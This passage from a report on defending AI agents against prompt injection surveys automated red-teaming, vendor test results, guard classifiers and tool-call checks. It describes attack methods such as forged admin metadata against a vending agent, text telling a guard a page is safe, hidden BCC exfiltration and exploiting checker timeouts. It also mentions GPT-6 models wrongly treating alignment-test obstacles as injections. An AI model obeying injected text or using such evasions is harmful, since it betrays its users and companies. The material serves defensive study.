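Part of this lead comes from being able to query the defender while writing an attack. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human attackers without queries and much better with them. GPT-Red did better still with the same kind of access. Wallace and colleagues warn that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack it never considers. The competition could not measure that ability because the organisers had already chosen the scenarios.

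A second test used ten data theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Both GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 had the same tools and could use what they learned from one task in the next. Averaged over three runs of each attacker, they progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. This test is better evidence than the first that the training itself helped, although ten tasks is a small sample.

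The most realistic test involved Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack included fake metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

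This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent with money to spend. It was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate, and few outside attackers would have such an accurate copy to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and by July new safeguards were in testing.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

The published injection tests cover the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's results, the share of attacks that succeeded ranges from almost none to nearly half. All the results below are the company's own.

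| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Known attacks on connected services such as email | 0% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the copied competition | under 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The first two rows show results from fixed tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August version, reports a perfect score on the first, but the older GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, so the test could hardly show improvement. In the second, the grader recorded one success, which people inspected and found to be a mistake.

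The other three rows differ mainly in which attacks they include. For the last row, OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked on a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each area of work out of training, along with all coding tasks that involve extensive tool use. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these sets. The two rows above the last one average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including many that were unlikely to work.

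An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose GPT-Red makes 1,000 attempts on a model, of which 100 are strong and succeed 35% of the time, and the other 900 always fail. The attack success rate is 3.5% over all attempts, but a test of only the strong attacks would give 35% (the model resists 65% of them). Both success rates are correct, but the 35% is closer to what a patient attacker can expect after finding something that works.

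The gap between direct and indirect injections probably has a different cause. In many of the direct tests, a user's message conflicts with an explicit rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the model only has to notice the conflict. An indirect injection sits among tool outputs that the agent needs for its task, and often no rule forbids the particular action it requests. Wrong labels and ambiguous tasks also make a score of 100% impossible on some of these tests, so the measured failure rates are too high, by an amount OpenAI does not report.

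Both the 84% figure and the figure under 4% come from the copied competition, but the first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, and the second is an average over attempts against GPT-5.6. The two figures therefore also can't be read as before and after.

Comparisons within one test do show large gains. On OpenAI's hardest direct test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The largest reported change was in resistance to attacks that imitate the agent's own reasoning, much like the forged notes in Ye and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In the copied competition, attacks succeeded less often against each successive model from GPT-5.3 on.

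It is harder to establish how much of this GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI says that ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the model did not start refusing legitimate requests, but its post gives no figures for either. Later models show at least one sign of excess suspicion. In the news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 relays OpenAI's observation that the GPT-6 models, released in October 2026, sometimes mistook obstacles in its alignment tests for prompt injections.

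The attacker and most of the tests also come from the company that made the defender. GPT-Red was developed from GPT-5.5, so it may overlook some of the same attacks as GPT-5.6. A low success rate for GPT-Red may also partly mean that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red usually writes. CoER's defender did much worse when a model from outside its training run wrote the attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. That is a significant gap for agents like the one in Atlas, which work from what a page looks like.

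### System cards and outside testers

Developers publish each new model's test results in a system card. In August 2026, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the average success rate of indirect attacks was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna is smaller than Sol, so these results fit Google's finding that more capable models are not necessarily safer, though the differences are slight.

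OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results from the same family of tests. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI had continued to train its models against automated attackers, so these figures again show how the company's own defence performed against its own attacks.

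The same card includes an outside test by Gray Swan, the host of the public competition. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra. The improvement therefore extends to attacks that OpenAI did not write.

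An attacker with 15 tries would still succeed in about one scenario in twelve, and the attacks were a fixed collection that nobody had revised to target Astra. The comparison may also favour Astra slightly, because OpenAI says the tested version had its safeguards enabled but does not describe the set-up for Sol. Some of the difference could therefore come from the safeguards rather than from training.

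These results will date quickly, because resistance measured on one model does not automatically carry over to its successor. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Google runs its attacks on each new version of Gemini for this reason. For Gemini models later than 2.5, the strongest test is Kurakin and colleagues' swarm of attackers, which found working injections for every version tested.

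Anthropic has also published results from outside testers, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, who ran a benchmark of 19 scenarios on several Claude models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a 0.1% success rate for a single attack attempt on that model, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview stayed close to zero. Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI's models come from a different set of attacks, so comparing the two sets of figures would not show which company's models are safer.

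How secure a model appears can depend as much on which results its developer reports as on the model itself. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by the kind of agent, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In one setting described by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

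## Classifiers that screen text in real time, and the Microsoft and NVIDIA detector

Even the most resistant models occasionally follow injected instructions, and a company that builds its agent on another company's model usually cannot retrain that model. It can still run a guard classifier alongside the agent and replace the classifier when new attacks appear.

The simplest guards read one incoming item at a time, such as an email or a web page. Others also read the user's request, a screenshot or the action the agent is about to take. The guard compares a score with a threshold and returns a label, sometimes with the suspicious passage or a short explanation. The harness then blocks the item, removes a passage, asks the user or only logs it.

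A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Judging a guard therefore requires both its detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags).

Where and when the guard runs determines how much it slows the agent. If it sits between the tool and the agent, a detected injection never reaches the model, but every item is delayed while it is checked. If it runs in parallel, the guard and the agent process the page at the same time, and the harness holds back only the next action. The guard can also run only when the agent proposes something risky, which adds no delay to most steps.

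### Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields, a service in Microsoft's Foundry platform for building AI applications, labels the text itself. Microsoft's documentation calls direct injections "user prompt attacks" and indirect injections "document attacks". The service checks the user's input for both, and tool responses for document attacks.

Each scan returns two true-or-false values. "Detected" is true if the classifier found an attack, and "filtered" is true if the service stopped the text. In annotate mode, which is separate from the blocking setting, the service returns "filtered" as false even when it detects an attack, so the text goes through unless the developer's own software acts on the warning.

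The documentation lists ten classes of document attack, including fraud, information gathering and encoded text. One example is a document with instructions for the assistant to announce a security breach on the company blog. A genuine request from a colleague can look the same, so some false positives are hard to avoid. Microsoft advises developers who get too many false positives to switch from blocking to annotating, check which classes cause them, and consider exempting trusted sources. Exempting trusted sources can be risky. In the ForcedLeak attack, the hostile text was in the company's own customer database, which many developers would exempt.

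Developers can also turn on a form of Spotlighting that encodes documents in base-64 so that they look unlike ordinary instructions. This lengthens the text, sometimes past the model's input limit. Nasr and colleagues defeated a version of Spotlighting that uses delimiters, but they did not test the base-64 version. Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for any of these features.

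A detection can also alert a company's security staff. Swift (2025), in *Defender for AI services*, describes how Microsoft combines Prompt Shields with activity monitoring and its records of known threats. An alert can include the prompt, the user's identity and the network address, so an analyst can see whether the same account also sent phishing links. This helps with an investigation, but in annotate mode the agent may already have acted. (Microsoft Defender can separately block an agent's tool calls before they run.)

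### Testing what caused an action

Honest and dishonest emails can both say "please pay this invoice", so the important question is whether the agent is about to pay because the user wanted it to or because the email said so. Two systems from 2026 test this by removing text and observing what changes.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, intervene only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or running code. For the user's request and for each tool output, they calculate how much the proposed call depends on it:

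Δ(X) = [ log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X) ] / |Y|

- Y is the proposed tool call, and |Y| is its length in tokens.
- C is everything the agent has read, and X is the piece under test.
- P is the probability a model gives to the call.

A tool output S raises an alarm when Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin. At the default, τ = 0, the alarm goes off when the tool output has more influence than the user's request.

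Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant proposes a 20-token call that would forward her invoices, and the call's log-probability is −4 with the full context, −6 without her request and −44 without the supplier's email. The request scores (−4 + 6) / 20 = 0.1 and the email scores (−4 + 44) / 20 = 2, so the email is flagged as the cause.

The same test can flag legitimate actions. If she asks the assistant to do what her landlord's notice says, the notice may well influence the payment more than her request does. CausalArmor therefore cleans a flagged passage instead of blocking it. A second model reads the passage with the request and the proposed tool, removes any instructions and keeps the relevant facts. The system also replaces the agent's reasoning after that passage with a placeholder, because the agent may already have written that it must follow the passage's instructions. Without this step,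 the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Commercial models rarely expose the probabilities this calculation needs, so the method computes them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. This assumes that the same passages influence both models. In tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, substitute models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

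On AgentDojo, CausalArmor cut the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 32.5% to 0.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 5.1% to 0.1% against Gemini 3 Pro. When there was no attack, CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks Gemini 3 Pro finished from 92.8% to 86.6% and made it take 22% longer. A defence that cleans every tool output, rather than only selected ones as CausalArmor does, reduced the share to 77.3% and made the model take 78% longer.

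A harder test used 115 customer service tasks in which an attacking model read the conversation and rewrote the product database to suit it. CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, but the attacker did not adapt its text to CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction over several passages so that none has much influence alone, or practise on the stand-in model if they know which one it is.

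They also prove that the chance of a malicious privileged action in a run of T steps is at most

T × M × e^−(β + γ),

where M is the number of malicious actions available, β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the passage is gone, and γ measures how much further the cleaned passage favours it. With T = 10, M = 5 and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.23%. With β + γ = 3, it is 2.49, which says nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The proof also assumes that cleaning worked, so it cannot show that cleaning will work on a new attack.

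*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's actions instead of probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and has the agent propose its next action under up to four conditions, without running any of the proposals.

| What the agent is asked | Original tool text | Text with suspect passages removed |
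|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Which action is pending? | Does that action survive? |
| A fixed question about the text | Which action does the text demand? | Does that demand disappear? |

The model answers a fixed question about whether the tool text is trying to steer the agent. If it is, the model quotes the passages responsible and names the action they would lead to. Ordinary software then deletes those passages. An alarm goes off if both the pending action and the action the model named disappear after the deletion while the user's request is still there. The bookkeeper's assistant would still read the next email, but it would no longer forward the invoices.

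Some attacks develop too slowly for this comparison to detect. For example, an injection may make an agent collect too much material for an authorised message, which the agent then sends to the right person. AgentSentry therefore also tracks the comparison's results over three successive tool returns and records the actions that earlier texts demanded. In 48 long tasks with over-collection attacks, switching off the three-step tracking raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 43.

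After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In 560 office cases, stopping at the alarm also prevented every attack, but the agent completed its task safely in only 55% of runs, compared with 92% when it continued.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with other defences on AgentDojo. These are their results with GPT-4o as the agent, averaged over three kinds of fixed attack. The last column is the share of harmless tasks in which the defence intervened.

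| Defence | Attack success | Safe task completion | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Text classifier (DeBERTa) | 9.8% | 27.2% | 64.9% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

CausalArmor did far worse here than in its own paper. The agent models and two of the three kinds of attack were different, and researchers who re-run a competitor's system have less reason to tune it. Its false positives did less harm than their rate suggests. When nobody attacked, the share of tasks GPT-4o finished fell only from 78% to 71% with CausalArmor, presumably because a cleaned text usually still contains the facts the agent needs.

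AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.39%. In a harder test, where injected text had to persist through long tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Of 36 attack variants built to exploit its mechanism, 19 worked on the agent without AgentSentry, and 2 of those still worked with it. Both presented a false recipient as plausible data, and deleting instructions does not help when the injected text contains only false information.

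The replays also raised the average time on harmless tasks from 17 to 38 seconds and multiplied the number of tokens by 2.5. Users would face this delay and extra token use on every task, whether or not there was an attack.

### WARD: training the guard against an attacker

Small classifiers are faster, but attackers who learned from failed attempts got past most of those Nasr and colleagues tested. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial training to the guard instead of the agent. The guard protects web agents and comes in two sizes, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. It takes the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot as input, and outputs a short explanation, the attacker's apparent goal, the injection's location and a label.

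The first of WARD's three training stages uses 177,585 examples, about half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones also have an added banner, message or pop-up, so the guard cannot treat every addition as an attack.

The second stage deals with attacks on the guard itself. WARD is a language model, so a page can contain text telling the guard that the page is safe. When such text appeared in both the page's code and the screenshot, the 2B guard's average detection rate rose from 41% before this stage to 100% after it, although the test used only one fixed version of the text.

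The third stage adds an adaptive attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, which gets up to five tries per page. Its weights never change, but it keeps notes on what worked and failed on the same page or site, and it can read the guard's explanations. A validator discards any text too weak to redirect an agent, since the attacker could otherwise get past the guard by writing something harmless. The guard's next round of reinforcement learning uses the attacks it missed, and gives it 1 point for the right label and location, 0.5 for the right label alone and nothing for a wrong label.

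This stage cut the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded from 28.75% to 5.62% for the smaller guard and from 21.88% to 3.12% for the larger. The tests used websites absent from training and gave the attacker ten tries per case. The attacker was the one used in training, so these figures may overstate how well WARD resists attacks, just as CoER's 0.2% did for its defender.

A test with an outside attacker, GPT-5.1, is more convincing. GPT-5.1 rewrote injections over several generations, in documents for tasks such as question answering and summarising. It succeeded in about 3% of 1,700 cases against either version of WARD and in 92% against PromptGuard. But Cao and colleagues give no false-positive rate for these documents. WARD was trained only on web pages, and a guard that flags all unfamiliar text would also do well on this test.

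WARD raised false alarms on 0.20% to 0.35% of steps in ordinary browsing tasks, compared with 5% to 14% for an earlier guard of the same kind. It took about 2.4 seconds per step on one GPU, while the agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds, so on average it would finish before the agent if the two ran in parallel.

One of WARD's failures resembles those of AgentSentry. A user wanted a list of second-hand bicycles in Berlin, and the attacker added to the page a search box containing ten invented offers, already in the requested format. WARD labelled the page harmless. The box contained no instructions for the agent, and Cao and colleagues warn that a stricter guard would also flag the helpful summaries that real websites display.

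### The Microsoft and NVIDIA detector

A delay of two and a half seconds is acceptable for a web agent whose reasoning takes longer than that, but far too slow for a service that has to inspect all of a company's traffic in real time. *Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025) describes a classifier that returns a result in less than eight milliseconds.

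Microsoft built the adversarial training pipeline and trained the classifier, a transformer similar to a language model but smaller. It also used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The post describes the general idea of training threat and defence models together, but not who or what wrote the attacks, how the attacker learned or how many rounds there were. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the method is closer to WARD's loop or to training on a stored collection of attacks.

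NVIDIA's engineers sped up the trained classifier by writing custom kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, and by fusing several operations into one so that the GPU spends less time moving intermediate results in and out of memory. This cut the time for the model's own calculation from 9.45 to 3.39 ms.

They also rewrote the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. Tokenizers can process a long text in parallel by first dividing it at the spaces, but the dense request strings in network traffic have few useful spaces. Microsoft found other places to split these strings, which let NVIDIA's tokenizer run 3.5 times as fast.

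The table gives the reported latency (the time from request to answer, including network time) and the reported throughput. The middle column is one second divided by the latency.

| Version | Latency | 1 second ÷ latency | Reported throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 1,239.67 ms | 0.81 | 0.81 requests a second |
| H100 GPU, standard software | 17.8 ms | 56 | 57 requests a second |
| H100 GPU, optimised | 7.67 ms | 130 | over 130 requests a second |

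The two right-hand columns are nearly the same, which suggests that each machine handled one request at a time. A GPU can usually process many requests together, so the H100 may be able to handle more than 130 a second, but each request might then take longer than 7.67 ms. The post has no measurements under heavier load, although it recommends the system for sudden bursts of traffic.

The companies advertise a 160-fold speed-up. Moving from the CPU to the GPU with standard software sped up the detector by a factor of about 70, and the joint optimisation by a further factor of 2.3. The first factor depends heavily on the CPU, which the companies do not identify in the post.

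Starosta and colleagues report detection accuracy above 95% on adversarial benchmarks. They do not name the benchmarks or say whether "accuracy" means the share of attacks caught or the share of all items labelled correctly. They also give no false-positive rate and report no test against an adaptive attacker. They report accuracy only for the optimised version, so the figure does not show whether the faster software changed any verdicts.

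The post describes malicious payloads and request strings but doesn't mention prompt injection. A malicious payload in a web request often has unusual symbols or structure, while an injection can be a polite paragraph in a supplier's email, so a detector trained on one may be of little use against the other. Adversarial training on network traffic also doesn't show that an agent's guard would withstand an adaptive attacker.

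The work does establish that a transformer classifier can be fast enough to inspect each item before passing it on. An agent step takes several seconds, so a 7.67 ms check adds negligible delay, and the guard could stand between the tool and the agent instead of running in parallel. This assumes that the items are about as long as the requests timed in the post, which does not give their length. Emails and web pages may be much longer.

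It is also unclear whether anyone uses the detector. Starosta and colleagues write that the improvements "will enable Microsoft to deploy" it, while NVIDIA announced the work as a research collaboration. Starosta and colleagues revised their post on 19 November 2025, two days after publishing it, and neither company appears to have announced a deployment or published a paper on the detector since.

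### Rare attacks and false alarms

The missing false-positive rate matters more than the 95% detection rate, because almost all the text a guard screens is harmless. Suppose a guard screens a million texts, of which 100 are attacks. If it detects 95% of the attacks and we assume a 1% false-positive rate, it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

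In general, if *b* is the share of texts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*d* × *b* / [ *d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*) ].

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.25% | 95 | 2,500 | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The middle row is close to WARD's rate per browsing step. Even at that rate, a security team would review about 26 false alarms for each true alarm. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five true alarms, so lowering the false-positive rate would help the team much more.

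Some companies report precision, which is the share of alarms that are real. TechIntelPro reports 95% precision for a separate detector of malicious AI prompts, which the security company Upwind built with NVIDIA's technology. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the data. A guard with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate has 95% precision when half the texts are attacks, but only 0.2% in the example above. Upwind's first stage discards traffic that is not going to a language model, which should make attacks on such models a larger share of the remaining traffic.

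False alarms interrupt the user's work. If a task involves 20 texts and each harmless one has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one, compared with 5% of tasks if the chance is 0.25%. In practice, false alarms are more common on some sites than others. With one agent, the smaller version of WARD flagged 1.84% of steps on a discussion forum and none on a map site, so someone whose agent reads forums all day would be interrupted far more often than the average rate suggests.

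The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. Blocking may end the task, while cleaning the text often lets it continue, as CausalArmor's results show. A slow check can also follow a fast one. If the second check kept 95% of the true alarms in the first example and only 5% of the false ones, about 90 true and 500 false alarms would remain. That calculation assumes that the second check errs independently of the first, but an attacker who can test texts against both will look for wording that fools both.

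Retraining on new attacks can make false positives more common without anyone noticing, as it did for the detector that learned to flag legitimate pop-ups. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, describes a precaution in which automated attackers continually test a deployed guard, and its developers retrain it on the attacks it missed and the legitimate prompts it blocked. They release the new version only if it still detects enough attacks and its false positives stay within a fixed limit.

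The classifier does not flag the other five attacks in the example, so they reach the agent as ordinary text. An attacker who has found them by trial and error will send many more like them.

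## Checking each tool call before it runs

An injection that gets past the classifier usually does no damage until the agent calls a tool. Software outside the agent can still stop it by checking each call before it runs and deciding whether to allow or block it. Another company can supply that software if the platform that runs the agent has an interface for it. In September 2025 Microsoft added such an interface to Copilot Studio, its platform for building business agents with little or no programming. Copilot Studio already screens incoming text for injections, and the interface lets outside software check the agent's tool calls as well.

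### What Copilot Studio sends

Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends a description of the proposed call to the security product's web address. The product returns a true-or-false field called blockAction and can include a reason. If blockAction is false, the tool runs and the user notices nothing. If it is true, the agent stops working and tells the user that their message was blocked.

Microsoft illustrates this for developers with an agent that emails a customer. The last column shows which parts every request must contain.

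| Part of the request | In the example | Required |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Send an email to the customer | Yes |
| Planner's reason for choosing the tool | The user wants to notify the customer | No |
| Recent chat | The agent asks which customer, and the user names John Doe | No |
| Recent tool outputs | The customer's email address, from a lookup | No |
| Tool definition | A tool that sends email, with To and BCC fields | Yes |
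| Input values | To: the customer's address. BCC: an unrelated outside address | Yes |
| Metadata | Identifiers for the agent, the conversation and the plan | Yes |

Nobody asked for a blind copy, and the customer would not see that one had been sent. The security product blocks the call and gives the reason as "noncompliant email address in the BCC field".

Microsoft leaves the product to detect that the address is wrong. The product could trace each value to its origin: the To address matches the result of the lookup, but the BCC address appears nowhere in the conversation or the tool outputs. It could also compare both addresses with a list of permitted domains, and the word "noncompliant" suggests a check like this.

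A real indirect injection would be harder to catch by tracing. The attacker's address would normally be in something the agent had read, so it would appear among the tool outputs just as the customer's address does. The product would then have to treat a customer database as a better source for a recipient than a stranger's email. A list of permitted domains would still block the call, but it would also block a copy to a legitimate new contact.

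The product can only allow or block a tool call. It cannot remove the BCC address and send the rest of the email, so the customer gets no message. In AgentSentry's tests, the agent finished far more tasks safely when it could continue from cleaned text than when it had to stop.

### One second to answer

The security product has 1,000 milliseconds to reply. If it misses the deadline, the check fails open, and the agent runs the tool as if the product had allowed it.

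This is only the default, according to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, who can choose "Block the query" for when the security product is late or returns an error. But according to a note on the same page, the tool still runs if no decision arrives within one second, and the developer documentation mentions no alternative. *Control 1.8*, a guide for US financial firms last checked against the settings in May 2026, also describes both options. A company that chooses blocking would be wise to switch off its security product briefly and see what its agents do.

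An invented example shows why Microsoft might have chosen to allow by default. Suppose the product misses the deadline on 0.5% of calls, at random, and a typical task needs 20 calls. If late answers count as "block", the share of harmless tasks that stop at least once is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%.

If late answers count as "allow", only 0.5% of harmful calls run unchecked. A product that catches 95% of the harmful calls it examines would then catch 94.5% of all harmful calls. Losing half a percentage point looks better than interrupting almost one task in ten.

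An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get a call through unchecked because the checker answered too late. If one such call is enough and the agent obeys the injection every time, an attacker who sends 200 emails will probably succeed at least once. An attack that needs two suspicious calls, such as a search followed by an email, is much less likely to succeed this way, because both answers would have to be late.

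Late answers are also unlikely to be random. When the product is down, every call goes unchecked until it recovers. An attacker might also cause delays with a very long document, since the request can include recent tool outputs and longer ones may take longer to analyse. Blocking calls by default when an answer is late stops attackers from using delays to get calls through unchecked, but it lets anyone who can overload the product halt the company's agents.

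Whether to allow or block late calls depends on what the agents can do. *Control 1.8* recommends allowing them for personal productivity agents and blocking them for agents that teams or the whole firm use. Administrators choose the setting for a whole environment (Copilot Studio's term for a separately managed group of agents and data) rather than for each tool. A company that wants to block late payment calls but allow late calendar searches would have to put the two kinds of agent in separate environments.

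The deadline also limits which methods the product can use. The Microsoft and NVIDIA detector would easily meet it, but nobody has shown that it recognises injections. WARD's guard would be too slow, and AgentSentry's replays probably would be too. The natural candidates left are fixed rules and small classifiers, although the classifiers have done poorly against adaptive attackers.

### Defender's three scenarios

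Microsoft's own security product, Defender, was the first to use the interface. In January 2026, Microsoft described three situations in which Defender would block a Copilot Studio agent.

In the first, a finance agent automatically processes everything that arrives in an invoice mailbox. It can update customer records, send confirmations and search a file of finance policies. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and email it back. Defender receives the proposed search, its query and the context from the email, and blocks the search before it runs. Administrators see the blocked step in the agent's activity history, and the security team gets an alert.

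This case resembles the bookkeeper's, except that no employee made a request. The email that started the run also contains the attack, so Defender has to compare the search with the agent's purpose, which is to handle invoices and basic finance questions, rather than with an honest user's request. But the interface has no field for the developer's instructions to the agent. Defender may get them from the inventory of Copilot Studio agents that Microsoft also gives it. An outside product would need its own record of what each agent is for.

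The second scenario involves an agent that summarises documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. A malicious employee adds instructions to a document that he is allowed to edit. The agent follows them and opens a file of transactions that it can read but he cannot. It then tries to email the contents to an outside domain. Defender blocks the email, although the agent has already read the file. The attempted email reveals the attack. Opening a file is ordinary work for this agent, so blocking that earlier call would have been harder to justify.

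In the third, an anonymous visitor questions a public support chatbot to find out which tools and data it has. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. Each question may look harmless on its own, so detection depends on the recent chat as well as the proposed call. Removing the customer information from the chatbot's knowledge base would protect customers even if Defender missed the probing.

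Microsoft calls these scenarios "inspired by observed and emerging AI attack techniques". They are illustrations, and the company does not report how often Defender catches such attacks or blocks legitimate work. In an earlier announcement, Microsoft gave "a known prompt injection pattern" as an example of what would trigger a block. An attacker may avoid matching a known pattern by rewording the injected text.

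Alerts require separate setup. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that without the Microsoft 365 connector, Defender keeps blocking but the alerts never reach its portal. An attacker could keep revising an injection while the security team saw nothing there. *Control 1.8* adds that blocked prompts may be missing from the records analysts search in Defender, an inconsistency Microsoft has acknowledged.

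### Text that can mislead the checker

The checker has an advantage over the agent because it only has to judge one proposed action. But to judge it well, it needs much of the untrusted text that misled the agent. If the checker is a language model, an attacker can write text that tells the agent to send a file and tells the checker that the transfer is routine. WARD's larger guard had this weakness until its developers trained it on such text.

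The planner's reason is not independent evidence either, because an agent that has accepted a false story about an audit will give the audit as its reason for emailing the accounts. CausalArmor therefore hides the agent's reasoning after a suspicious passage.

A checker could ignore these fields and use only the user's message, the tool and the input values. Nothing in a supplier's email could then influence it directly. However, if the bookkeeper asked the agent to pay the attached invoice, the checker could not check whether the account number came from the invoice. Even with the full context, it may be unable to determine whether the invoice is genuine. False data posed the same difficulty for AgentSentry.

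The platform sends only recent messages and tool outputs, and Microsoft marks both as optional, so a product has to handle requests without them. It may also miss the start of an attack that unfolds over a long conversation, unless it keeps its own history.

Sharing the extra context reduces privacy, because a company that connects an outside security product sends some of its data to that product's provider. According to Microsoft, customers cannot choose which data Copilot Studio shares, and the provider may store or process it outside the customer's region.

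### Calls the platform does not report

Microsoft's interface covers only agents in which a model chooses the steps. Copilot Studio skips the check for its older "classic" agents. A coding assistant on an employee's laptop or an agent that the company built elsewhere would not call the interface.

Waldrep argues in *Webhook vs Egress* that any check that runs only when the platform requests it has a weakness, because an injection might steer an agent towards a route that the platform does not monitor. The security product would then never receive a request that it could block. Waldrep prefers a network firewall that all of the agent's outgoing traffic has to pass through. He develops one, Pipelock, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he also describes the limits of his approach. If an agent reads and changes records entirely inside Salesforce, none of that activity passes through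 an outside firewall. A firewall also fails when the agent can reach the internet without going through it. Waldrep concludes that most serious deployments will need both kinds of check.

Copilot Studio does not provide that second barrier automatically. According to Microsoft's *Enable Global Secure Access for Copilot Studio agents*, traffic through custom connectors, which link agents to outside services, by default goes straight to the internet without network security controls. Administrators have to turn on a separate service to route it through such controls.

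Some leaks also pass through actions that look harmless. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports on a different Microsoft agent, which could email its own user without asking for approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image could carry private download links to the attacker. A checker that looked only at the recipient would have approved the email. To catch the leak, it would also have had to inspect the body and account for how the email program displays images.

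ForcedLeak used the same trick in the agent's reply, which is not a tool call. A check like Copilot Studio's could have examined the earlier database search, but the search might have seemed reasonable because an employee had just asked the agent to look at a lead.

### Palo Alto Networks and Zenity

Other companies' products can use the interface too. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security* (2025) announced one such connection in October 2025. Prisma AIRS, the company's AI security product, receives each proposed tool call with the user's prompt, the chat history and data about the conversation. To connect it, a customer registers an application in Microsoft's identity system, authorises Prisma AIRS to work with that application and enters the product's address in Copilot Studio's administration pages.

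Anyone with the product can confirm that much. Palo Alto also advertises that Prisma AIRS stops prompt injection, memory manipulation and emails to the wrong recipient without slowing down the business, but it publishes no tests to support this. It offers to map each agent's permissions, which could supply some of the information about an agent's purpose that is missing from the interface.

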